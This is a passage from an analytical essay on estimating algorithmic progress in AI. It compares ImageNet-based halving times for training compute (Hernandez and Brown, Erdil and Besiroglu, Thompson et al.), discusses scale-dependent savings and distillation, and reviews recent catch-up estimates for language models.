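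Small differences between these accuracies deserve little weight. Some of the extra photographs belong to private collections, and researchers have spent years choosing methods that do well on the same test images. AlexNet's score is also uncertain. *MAPS* (2026) lists 56.5% for a widely used reimplementation, 6.5 points below the usual figure. That gap is larger than the 2.7 points by which the record rose between NoisyStudent and the last entry in the table.

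Thompson and colleagues examined 1,058 papers from five areas of AI to estimate how compute rises as error falls, and revised their analysis in 2022. For ImageNet, they plotted each network's error against the number of operations it needs to process an image. The number of operations grew with about the ninth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error, so halving the error took about 500 (2^9) times as much computation. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to 128 to about 15,000 times as much computation for each halving.

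According to one theoretical argument, training compute should grow with at least the fourth power of the factor by which error falls. Halving the error takes at least four times as much data. If the number of parameters has to grow in line with the data, the network also becomes at least four times as large, and because training compute depends on the product of the two, it rises at least 16-fold. Actual networks needed far more. As a crude check, NoisyStudent had a bit less than a third of AlexNet's top-1 error and used around 40,000 times the training compute, which works out to about the ninth power. Two networks can't establish a law, and this ratio includes the benefit of seven years of improvement in methods. Reaching NoisyStudent's error with the methods of 2012 would have taken even more compute.

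Thompson and colleagues projected from their results that cutting top-1 error from 11.5%, the best at the time of their analysis, to 5% would take 100,000 times more compute and cost around $100 billion. The compute estimate depends heavily on the method. It matches the 14th power, which they found when they measured the capacity of the hardware used in training. The ninth power, which they found using operations per image, would give only about 1,800 times. An exponential curve, which fitted the data about as well, gave 10 trillion times. They didn't expect anyone to pay these amounts. They meant the projections to show how much more efficient methods or hardware would have to become, and they concluded that deep learning could not reach such targets along its current path.

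When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to their analysis, they found that three years of better algorithms were worth about a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every 11 months, faster than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. However, Thompson and colleagues suspect that this rate may apply mainly to accuracies away from the cutting edge and less to setting records. They also mention that finding better algorithms may itself take more compute. If they are right, research at the frontier makes less progress than the falling compute for old accuracies would suggest. So measuring at the frontier doesn't guarantee a faster rate, although Hernandez and Brown's argument might leave that impression.

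### Pricing a point of accuracy

A power law can convert points of accuracy into compute, which addresses the complaint that points have no constant value. With the ninth power, going from 70% to 71% takes about 1.4 times as much compute, and going from 90% to 91% takes 2.6 times as much. A record near the top of the scale therefore counts for more, as it should. The conversion is imprecise, since the confidence interval gives a range of 2.1 to 4.3 times for the step from 90% to 91%, but it is better than treating all points as equal.

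Another complaint is that records mix better methods with higher spending, and most of those in the table do. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the compute used in leading AI systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, mostly because researchers ran more machines for longer. A later statistical analysis can try to estimate how much compute, data and algorithms each contributed, but sometimes the people who set a record run the comparison themselves.

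Chen and colleagues did this for the last model in the table. They searched for a better optimiser, the rule that decides how far to shift each parameter during training. Their program started from a standard optimiser, made random changes to its code, and kept the versions that trained small networks best. Each search produced 200,000 to 300,000 candidate programs and tested 20,000 to 30,000 of them. The whole effort took the equivalent of about 3,000 days on one TPU chip, spread over many chips. They found Lion, a simple rule that uses less memory than the best-known alternative.

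They then trained BASIC-L, an existing design, with Lion instead of its previous optimiser. Its accuracy rose from 90.9% to 91.1%, just past the record of 91.0%. The improvement came from the method, although the team needed a very large training run to demonstrate it. In other experiments, Lion cut the compute needed to pre-train image networks by up to five times. So a method that sets a record can also save compute at lower accuracies, and someone who only tracked progress at AlexNet's accuracy would learn about it late or not at all.

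The same experiment shows how a ceiling on accuracy can hide an improvement. Chen and colleagues also tested BASIC-L "zero-shot", before it had trained on ImageNet's own labelled photographs. On this harder version of the task, Lion raised accuracy from 85.7% to 88.3%, removing 18% of the errors, compared with about 2% on the usual version. Some of the remaining "errors" are reasonable answers for photographs that show several things, so even a perfect program would have trouble getting close to 100%.

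### The record in 2026

The 91.1% reached with Lion in February 2023 may still be the record. CoCa is first at 91.0% on two leaderboards, CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), last updated in May, and OpenCodePapers, but both are evidently incomplete because they omit the Lion result. *OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023) claims state-of-the-art results on most of the 22 benchmarks tested, and someone may have claimed an ImageNet score above 91.1%. But there is little sign of competition for the record, since the best 2024 score on OpenCodePapers' list is 89.5%.

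Researchers still use ImageNet, mostly to compare networks of similar size or speed. *ReGLA* (2026) claims the best accuracy within several size classes, including 76.4% for networks with about 3 million parameters, and measures how long each network takes on an iPhone. *LiAuto-MindViT* (September 2026) reports 83.9% for a network with 37 million parameters and emphasises that larger rivals are less accurate. *Beyond MACs* (2026) groups networks by accuracy and compares their speeds on several kinds of chip. This resembles Hernandez and Brown's approach, but it concerns the efficiency of running a network rather than training one. Other researchers use ImageNet to show that an unfamiliar idea works at all. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) reports 72.5% for a new type of network and says explicitly that it isn't competing for the record.

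The record score in image classification has hardly risen since 2022, but the field as a whole seems to have advanced more than that, since networks a small fraction of CoCa's size now score in the eighties. The lack of new records is probably due more to the test than to the methods, as people have less reason to pay for a huge training run when they can gain at most a few tenths of a point.

Harder tests still leave room to measure progress at the frontier, but they now saturate quickly too. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that AI systems reach top scores within months on tests that their designers expected to last for years. ImageNet gave researchers more than a decade of comparable records, and a series of short-lived tests can't replace it unless someone finds a way to put their scores on a common scale.

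## The case for fitting one family of curves

Retraining old networks gives a reliable measurement, but only at one accuracy, and measuring at the frontier requires guessing how far old methods could have gone. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted an equation to about a decade of published ImageNet results, without training any networks. The equation predicts a network's accuracy from its training compute, the number of images it trained on, and the year it appeared. With it, one can draw a scaling curve for each year and read off the fall in compute at any accuracy, old or new.

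Fitting one family of curves uses much more evidence, drawing on 124 networks where Hernandez and Brown's halving time rests on six. It also seems to remove the need to pick a target. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the work, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) object that Hernandez and Brown's method can give rates about ten times apart depending on whether the target is easy or hard. A bigger training run can bring an old network up to an easy target, so better methods seem to matter little there, while they seem to explain almost everything when the target is hard.

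### 124 networks and one equation

The dataset extends the one Thompson and colleagues assembled. For each network, Erdil and Besiroglu used the top-1 accuracy its designers published. They calculated training compute either from the network's design and the length of its training, or from the chips used and the training time, often with the usual assumption that the chips ran at 30% of peak speed.

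They took at most three of the best models from each paper. They left out later re-implementations of old networks, whose reported accuracies they found unreliable, and networks found by architecture search, which they thought were likely to scale differently. The last rule should exclude EfficientNet, the network behind the final step of Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold fall. The limit of three also favours large, accurate networks over small, efficient ones, since a paper's best models are usually its largest. The equation therefore mostly describes networks built for accuracy, even when someone uses it to estimate the compute needed for a modest score.

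The fitted equation is

accuracy = S(C) × S(D), with

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Because S(C) and S(D) are multiplied, more compute can't fully make up for a lack of data, or vice versa. As compute grows without limit, S(C) approaches 1 and accuracy approaches S(D).

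The coefficients give sensible accuracies when compute and images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's. Both logarithms are then zero for AlexNet, and its predicted accuracy is 0.709 × 0.856, or about 61%, against the usual figure of 63%. The equation also comes close for ViT-H/14, a network from 2020. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Besiroglu's research organisation Epoch AI, puts that network's training compute at 4 × 10^21 FLOP and its accuracy at 89%. The network was trained on about 300 million images, and the equation gives 88%. The match suggests that these are the right units, but it is weak evidence of how well the equation predicts, because ViT-H/14 was one of the networks in the fit.

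When C and D are fairly large, the error is roughly e^−C + e^−D. One term comes from too little compute and the other from too little data, as in scaling laws for language models. With these coefficients, ten times as much compute reduces the compute term by about 30%, and a year of better methods reduces it by about 15%.

The same coefficients also predict that, with AlexNet's compute and number of training images held fixed, accuracy rises from 61% in 2012 to 73% in 2017. Reaching 73% with 2012 methods would have taken about 300 times AlexNet's compute.

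It is hard to fit seven unknowns (the six coefficients and an overall noise level) reliably to so few networks. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore gave each coefficient a prior, a starting assumption that favours values near zero unless the data outweigh it. Without priors, about 5% of their trial fits produced unrealistic values for the effect of data. They estimated the uncertainty of their results with the bootstrap, which involved drawing a new dataset at random from the old one, fitting the equation again, and repeating this 100 times. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on which networks happened to be in the dataset.

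### From the coefficients to nine months

A year of better methods adds 0.159 to C. Extra compute adds the same amount if it grows by a factor of e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. A network designed a year later therefore needs about 2.8 times less compute to reach the same C, and the halving time is

ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years,

or about 8 months. The published figure of nine months is the average over the bootstrap fits, 8.95 months. It is higher because some of those fits gave very slow progress.

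The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Efficiency improves tenfold every year at the fast end and by 40% at the slow end. If this interval comes from the same 100 fits as the coefficients, each end depends on two or three fits, so the width of the interval is also uncertain.

The paper also gives the growth of effective compute as 100.96% a year. This makes sense only in log points, where 100 log points means growth by a factor of e, or 2.72, because ordinary growth of 101% a year would mean a doubling every 12 months, not every 8 or 9. Later users have read it this way. *GATE* uses 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and Tadepalli uses 0.92 log points, both of which equal a factor of 2.5 a year, or a doubling every nine months.

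### How much of the progress was algorithmic

Erdil and Besiroglu also used Shapley values to estimate how much of the rise in accuracy came from better methods and how much from more compute and data. They switched the year, compute and data from an old network's values to a new one's, one at a time, and recorded how much each switch added to the predicted accuracy. Since these amounts depend on the order of the switches, they averaged over every possible order.

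Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms account for 64.9% of the improvement. Both networks trained on the same images, so compute accounts for the rest. Between ResNeXt-101, a later relative of ResNet-50, and BiT-L, which trained on far more photographs, algorithms account for only 24.9%, compute for 49.8% and data for 25.4%. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute roughly 45% of the improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. They also find that more than three quarters of the algorithmic part comes from making better use of compute, and the rest from making better use of data.

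The equation uses the same yearly trend for algorithmic progress throughout, so the drop in the algorithmic share after ResNeXt-101 doesn't show that progress slowed. The share falls because compute and data grew faster in the later period. These shares also don't measure what any particular network's designers contributed, because the equation represents a method only by its date.

The table of shares has a mistake in another column, which lists reductions in error rate. The reductions from AlexNet to ResNet-50 (23.7 percentage points) and from ResNet-50 to BiT-L (10.4) add up to 34.1, but the table lists 24.2 from AlexNet to BiT-L. The other rows imply about 13.8 points for the first step. The shares themselves look reasonable, because three or four years of the fitted trend and a several-fold increase in compute would produce a split of about two to one.

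### Does the rate depend on the target?

To support their objection to fixed targets, Erdil and Besiroglu used the equation to calculate halving times at five accuracies. The next table shows these alongside halving times recalculated from the published coefficients, for 1.28 million training images and the year 2017. The last column repeats the calculation without the yearly trend in effective data.

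| Target top-1 accuracy | Published halving time (months) | Recalculated for 2017 (months) | Without the data trend (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| 88% | 0.67 | no finite cost | no finite cost |

The tenfold spread depends entirely on the last row. From 60% to 84%, the halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4.

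The last row also conflicts with the equation. With AlexNet's number of images, D was 1.783 in 2012, and S(1.783) gives a ceiling of 85.6% for that year's methods. The yearly trend in D raises the ceiling to 86.7% by 2017, but the ceiling doesn't pass 88% until 2023, after the paper appeared. For most of the period, then, no finite amount of compute would reach 88% with the standard training set, so the compute required can't have been halving.

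A larger training set would make 88% reachable, though in 2012 this would have taken about 28 times as many images. But a larger set would also lengthen the halving time at 84%, and no single dataset size seems to produce all five published numbers. The table doesn't include the number of images, so somebody should check the calculation behind it before relying on the last row.

The smaller spread in the other rows is not strong evidence either. That spread comes from the yearly trend in effective data, which raises the ceiling a little each year and so helps most with targets just below it. The trend is estimated at 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, so it could easily be zero. If it is zero, the required compute halves every 8.1 months at every accuracy below the ceiling.

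This is because, in the equation, a year of progress adds the same amount to C for a small training run as for a huge one, so it saves the same share of compute at every accuracy. The third approach can therefore provide a rate for AlexNet's accuracy and a rate for the frontier, but it can't test whether they differ, because its equation makes them nearly equal. Testing this would require an equation in which the benefit of a year's progress can vary with compute, and probably a larger dataset.

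Real targets might still have very different rates. Hernandez and Brown's check at ResNet-50's accuracy used networks that people actually trained, but only two of them.

### Nine months against sixteen

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons why their halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, which makes progress look slow. Their table doesn't support this. For a target accuracy of 60%, slightly below AlexNet's, it gives a halving time of 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

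The other reason is software. Chip makers supply libraries of optimised routines for the standard operations in a neural network, and these have improved a great deal. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown's comparison missed this part of the progress because they ran AlexNet with modern libraries. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library finishes the same number of operations sooner. Faster libraries also don't change the compute figures that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated from the design of some networks.

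Software libraries could affect the results for networks whose compute Hernandez and Brown estimated from training time. If better software raised chips from 20% of their peak speed to 40%, while the estimate assumed 30% throughout, a later network would appear to need half as many operations as an earlier one that did the same work. Measured progress would then be too fast because of an error in the operation count, rather than because Hernandez and Brown had overlooked something. The size of the effect depends on how many networks' compute they estimated this way and how those networks' utilisation changed.

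More likely, the equation doesn't describe small training runs well. If the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy had halved every 7.7 months from 2012 to 2019, it would have fallen about 1,900-fold. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold reduction, with EfficientNet-b0 passing over the training images four times. To reach 1,900-fold, that network would have to match AlexNet after less than a tenth of one pass. A smaller network could see more images for the same compute, but it is hard to believe that any 2019 method came close to a 1,900-fold reduction.

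Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset contains few networks that could have corrected this. Replying to readers of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* on the forum LessWrong, they say that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and that researchers have little reason to make algorithms work well on small budgets. If the advantage of new methods grows with scale, a curve fitted mainly to large networks will exaggerate the progress at AlexNet's accuracy. The nine-month estimate might then be fair for larger runs but poor for small ones.

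Chance may also explain some of the gap. Erdil and Besiroglu call their result consistent with a halving time of 16 months, which lies inside their 95% interval. However, it falls just outside the 80% interval that Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a tool for forecasting advanced AI, uses for the same estimate. That interval starts at 0.244 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving every 15 months.

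Other researchers have sometimes treated the two numbers as one series. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the nine-month result as an extension of Hernandez and Brown's analysis to 2022, with an even faster rate. This suggests that progress sped up after 2019, but the nine-month result isn't evidence of that, because it comes from a different method and covers most of the same years. Tadepalli lists the nine-month result among estimates that hold performance fixed "by design", which is true of the equation but could suggest that somebody trained networks to a fixed accuracy.

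### What the yearly trend picks up

The equation can separate better methods from more compute only because people trained both small and large networks in the same year. Comparing networks from the same year shows the effect of compute, and comparing networks with similar compute across years shows the effect of methods. But the largest training runs also grew from year to year, so the two effects can't be fully separated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports the same difficulty with a simple regression on AI models in general, which gives an efficiency gain of about 20-fold a year, with an interval from 7 to 40.

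Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) describes a more serious problem. Labs choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are, and a dataset of published models doesn't record the quality of the methods. If labs with better methods also use more data, some of the improvement due to the methods is attributed to the data, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If better methods let a lab use less data, the estimate is too high.

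Whitfill's example is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Erdil, Besiroglu and others applied a similar approach to more than 200 language models and found a halving time of about eight months. Whitfill simulated the bias using that paper's dataset sizes and dates. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact values depend on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

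When researchers train language models with one fixed method and vary only the data, the effect of data on error has an exponent of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the fit to published models. Taken at face value, this means the estimated rate of progress was too high by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

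Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost all estimates of this type, and it isn't obvious which way it would push the ImageNet result. Companies with strong research teams also had the most chips, which would make measured progress too slow. But researchers designed some clever networks to run on phones and trained them with little compute, which would make measured progress too fast. The error could be large in either case. If the true effect of compute were twice the fitted 0.154 and the yearly trend stayed the same, the halving time would be 16 months. Training one design at many sizes would test whether accuracy rises with compute as the equation predicts.

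The estimates of nine months for images and eight months for language models come from the same general method and could share the same bias, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

One reader on LessWrong objected to using the split between compute and algorithms to predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. The reader argued that people find better algorithms by running experiments, so "compute causes algorithmic progress" and the yearly trend includes the benefit of those experiments. Another reader replied that most of the experiments are small, so a limit on the largest training runs wouldn't affect them. This disagreement can't be settled with the equation, which includes only the compute that went into each finished network. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the related possibility that much of the apparent progress in language models over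 time comes from steadily growing compute budgets.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge most of the weaknesses of their fit. Several quite different sets of coefficients match the data about equally well, and one of the alternatives matched best in 2% to 5% of the bootstrap fits. They wanted to estimate progress separately for each year but had too few networks from the early years. They say their results should not be taken to mean that progress has been constant. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make a similar complaint about research on AI software generally, where often only an average growth rate is available and people have to assume a steady pace.

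The data side of the equation is even less well supported. More than half the networks trained on exactly the same images, so there is little evidence of what more images would do. The networks that did use more usually trained first on a different collection and then on ImageNet, which isn't the same as having more ImageNet photographs. Erdil and Besiroglu tried to allow for this with an extra term, but it didn't improve the fit. The 85.6% ceiling depends on these poorly known coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a 2021 network that scored around 87% without extra training data. At exactly 87%, the equation would put its training compute at tens of millions of times AlexNet's, far beyond any image classifier of the time, so the true ceiling is probably higher.

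They also call ImageNet "just a bad benchmark" and used it because old networks have no scores on newer, better tests. Some methods raise ImageNet scores without helping on other photographs, and the equation includes those gains in algorithmic progress. No one seems to have repeated the fit with networks from after 2022. A new fit would have more networks, but if most were again large ones trained for high accuracy, it would still provide little evidence about how much compute it takes to match AlexNet.

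## Why the two rates come apart

In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, a year of better methods saves about the same share of compute in every training run, so the rate of progress is almost the same at an old accuracy as at the frontier. But some real methods save a larger share in large runs than in small ones, and others a smaller share. People who reach an old accuracy later may also have help that the first team lacked, such as a published method or the use of the first team's network.

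### When a saving carries over

Suppose that a network's error falls with training compute according to

error = k × (A × C)^−a,

where C is physical compute, A is the efficiency of the method, and k and a are constants. A × C is then effective compute. Solving for the compute needed to reach a chosen error gives

C = (1/A) × (k/error)^(1/a).

If researchers double A, the compute C needed to reach any given error halves. Matching AlexNet and setting a new record both take half as much compute as before. Catch-up efficiency and frontier efficiency then improve at the same rate, so measuring catch-up efficiency, which is easy, also gives the rate for frontier efficiency.

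The same result holds without a power law, as long as error depends only on the product A × C. The curve can even flatten out well above zero. The new method must do as well as the old method would with some multiple of the compute, and that multiple must be the same for small and large runs. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic scale, every point on the curve then moves left by the same distance.

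The condition fails if the exponent changes. Suppose an old method has an error rate of C^−0.10 and a new one C^−0.12, where C is compute as a multiple of the amount at which both methods get every image wrong.

| Target error | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 320 | 3.2× |
| 0.25 | 1.05 million | 104,000 | 10× |
| 0.125 | 1.07 billion | 34 million | 32× |

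Each time the target error is halved, the compute saving is multiplied by another 3.2. If researchers took four years to get from the old method to the new one, the required compute halved every 2.4 years for an error of 0.5 and every 1.2 years for an error of 0.25. Two people each tracking one of these targets would correctly report rates that differ by a factor of two.

The curves can also cross. A new method with a better exponent but a worse constant k needs more compute than the old one for easy targets and less for hard ones, so someone tracking an easy target would see no progress. A method that helps small runs but not large ones has the opposite effect, because it reduces the compute needed to reach an old accuracy but doesn't raise the record accuracy. We therefore can't infer which rate is faster just from knowing that the condition fails.

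### What the image networks can tell us

Hernandez and Brown's learning curves give some evidence of why the two rates differ. ResNet-50 was more accurate than VGG-11 at every amount of training compute. VGG-11 did not have the same advantage over AlexNet, so at least one advance in accuracy did not reduce the compute needed to match AlexNet.

However, one network can be more accurate than another at every amount of compute and still need half as much compute to reach one accuracy but a twentieth as much to reach another. These curves also follow one network of fixed size through one training run, whereas a scaling curve uses whatever size suits each compute budget. A large network may do badly on a small budget because it is too large. Shrinking ResNet-50 halved the compute it needed to match AlexNet, and a smaller version of VGG-11 might also have done better.

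A more direct test compares how far the required compute fell at two accuracies over the same years. Between ResNet-50's appearance in December 2015 and EfficientNet's in May 2019, the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy fell about tenfold, from GoogLeNet's level to EfficientNet-b0's. Hernandez and Brown report that the compute needed for ResNet-50's much higher accuracy also fell tenfold, but OpenAI's public table implies a 23-fold fall. The ImageNet evidence is therefore compatible both with a reduction that is equal at every accuracy and with one that grows with accuracy.

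One of EfficientNet's ideas might well save more compute at high accuracies. Its designers enlarge a network by increasing its depth, width and image resolution together in fixed proportions. Hernandez and Brown note that this can save fivefold or more compared with cruder ways of enlarging a network. They don't give the saving at different sizes, but the method presumably matters more the larger the network gets. Training AlexNet's and EfficientNet's designs at several sizes would show how much the exponents differ.

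### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this experiment with language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained both designs on the same web text, at sizes from about 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They measured error by the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the part that no model could remove.

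The remaining loss fell with the 0.067th power of compute for the LSTM and the 0.093rd power for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With these exponents, the formula above predicts that reducing the remaining loss from 3.4 to 2.5 should multiply the saving by 3.6. That would raise it from 7.9 to about 28, which is very close to 29.

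Most of the other improvements tested in *On the Origin* gave small savings that hardly changed with scale. An early-style Transformer and a modern one had nearly the same exponent, 0.089 and 0.093. The exception was a change in how builders divide compute between a larger network and more text. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favoured larger networks, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases both equally. Under the formula in *On the Origin*, the saving from switching to the newer rule falls from about 2.6-fold at 10^16 FLOP to almost nothing at 10^18, then rises to 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, roughly the scale of large models in 2023.

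Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 2023 levels of compute. They estimate a total saving of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM, the product of 352-fold from switching to an early Transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold from everything else. The first two gains depend on scale and together make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^15 FLOP, switching from the LSTM to a modern Transformer reduced the compute needed only 7.9-fold.

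The extrapolation is much less certain than the experimental results. The largest runs used less than about 10^18 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the trend by at least four orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, would put the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that the Transformer's advantage grew within the tested range, but its size in the largest models is very uncertain.

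Earlier statistical work attributed a smaller gain to the Transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a sevenfold saving, equal to about a fifth of all algorithmic gains over nine years in logarithmic terms. (*On the Origin* cites the same work for a 60-fold figure, perhaps from another version.) The earlier paper warns that its estimate could be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively, and the later experiments suggest that it did.

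In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with weaker evidence. His team tested improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed about 3.5-fold, whereas he estimates that the Transformer reduces it 10- to 50-fold in large training runs. But the team relied mostly on other papers, rather than tests at several model sizes, to decide which improvements depend on scale. Also, one of the three, FlashAttention, speeds up the same operations instead of reducing their number.

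Other improvements may depend on scale too. *On the Origin* puts the saving from mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only a few parts of a large network for each piece of text, at a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two estimates that grow with compute, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10^20. By contrast, it also cites a result that filtering out poor training text helps small runs, but that with enough compute it may be best not to filter at all. Someone who measured only the compute needed to reach an old capability would overrate filtering and underrate mixture-of-experts.

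### Progress without new inventions

When savings grow with scale, efficiency can seem to improve even though nobody has invented anything. *On the Origin* gives the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that are all built the same way but trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at the assumed factor of two.

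If methods stop improving, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy stops falling, and catch-up efficiency correctly shows no progress. But frontier efficiency compares today's methods with old ones at the current record, so it keeps rising as long as larger training runs push the record to levels where the old methods do worse and worse. Part of a fast frontier rate may therefore come from spending on compute rather than from research done in the same years.

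*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that this explains much of the eight-month halving time estimated for language models. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the compute levels of 2025 than at those of 2018. A statistical fit could then count that difference as a tenfold improvement over those years, even if nobody had changed the Transformer. A reader replied that the fit could avoid this mistake by comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute in different years. This is right in principle, but the data may not separate compute from time well enough, as with the ImageNet fit.

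The same article quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, who suggested in 2018 that twenty good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the best results of 2017 in about three years, given a large budget and the hardware, data and general software tools of 2017. If he is right, researchers would have found many of the improvements soon after getting larger computers.

The history of the Chinchilla rule fits this fairly well. The older rule did little harm until training runs became very large, and researchers corrected it soon afterwards. Extending the scaling curve of a 2012 method would then overstate how much compute a capable 2012 team would have needed, since the team wouldn't have kept using a method that was failing. Hernandez and Brown's definition excludes such adaptation because it allows only scaling up and some tuning. That keeps the definition clear, but it also counts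 as research progress some improvements that may have followed almost automatically from better hardware. Christiano's claim is a guess about an experiment nobody can run, so the size of the correction is hard to estimate.

### What followers get from leaders

Even if a new method saved the same share of compute at every accuracy, followers could still progress faster than leaders by learning from them. The most direct way is distillation, in which a new network, the student, trains on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student learns more from each photograph than it would from a label, because the teacher can give a probability for every category instead of naming just one. For example, the student might learn that a particular strawberry looks a little like an apple and nothing like a container ship.

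Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that learned from a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% of BERT's compute, a saving of more than thirtyfold. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Anyone starting with neither model would have needed 103% of BERT's compute to get DistilBERT. Distillation saves compute only if someone has already trained the larger model, or if many smaller models learn from it.

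The thirtyfold figure probably also overstates how much the teacher contributed. The last few percent of performance tend to take a lot of compute, as they did for AlexNet, so a model trained from scratch to 97% of BERT's score would also have needed less compute than BERT. That model is the fair baseline for measuring the teacher's contribution.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, but generally doesn't raise the frontier. Epoch AI explains that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce the best model with less compute, but it can't use another 10^25 FLOP to produce a better one. There are partial exceptions. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5. In image classification, NoisyStudent used a teacher network to label extra photographs, then trained a network at least as large on them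 and set a record. That record depended on the extra photographs as well as the teacher.

The 44-fold fall in the training compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy doesn't include any savings from distillation, because the networks in that comparison were trained from scratch. In this respect, the image series is a cleaner measure of algorithmic progress than comparisons of recent language models, whose developers often don't disclose whether they used a teacher model.

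Later image networks borrowed ideas from earlier ones, such as ResNet's residual connections. The next record-setting network can use published ideas too, but it can't rely on distillation, because there is no better network for it to learn from. Catch-up savings should therefore carry over to the frontier reasonably well if most of them come from published ideas, but not if most come from distillation.

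Followers also know that their target is reachable. The first team to attempt a new accuracy can't be sure that a design will reach it, and may use a lot of compute on designs that don't. A follower can stop when a run falls behind the published result. Nobody seems to have measured how much compute this saves, and the usual figures wouldn't include the saving, since they cover only the final training run.

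Later models don't always need less compute to reach the same performance. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compared Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, with Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, two families of openly published models from 2023. Gopher needed roughly a tenth of the compute to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, so two years of public research had not made up for DeepMind's advantage. The article's author suspects that the advantage came from Gopher's training data, which included about twenty times as much text from books.

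The same article proposes that distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a language model of fixed quality falls about threefold a year. In another exchange under the article, a commenter objected that inventing distillation gives only a one-time improvement, after which small models should improve at the same rate as the large ones they learn from. The author replied that this is enough for the compute needed to keep falling, because if next year's teacher is better, a 40-billion-parameter student may do as well as a 100-billion-parameter student does today.

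The reply seems right about the resources needed to reach a fixed capability. But it also implies that this part of catch-up efficiency depends on continued progress at the frontier. If the leaders stopped producing better teacher models, followers would soon run out of efficiency gains from this source.

### Sixteenfold or sixtyfold a year

The largest estimates of catch-up efficiency come from recent language models. The eight-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models* means that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell roughly threefold a year. That estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, estimates a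 fall of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and scores from Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index averaged ten tests. At every five points on the index, he found the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then fitted a line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and calculated the yearly fall in compute from its slope. Some of his results follow.

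| Index score | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
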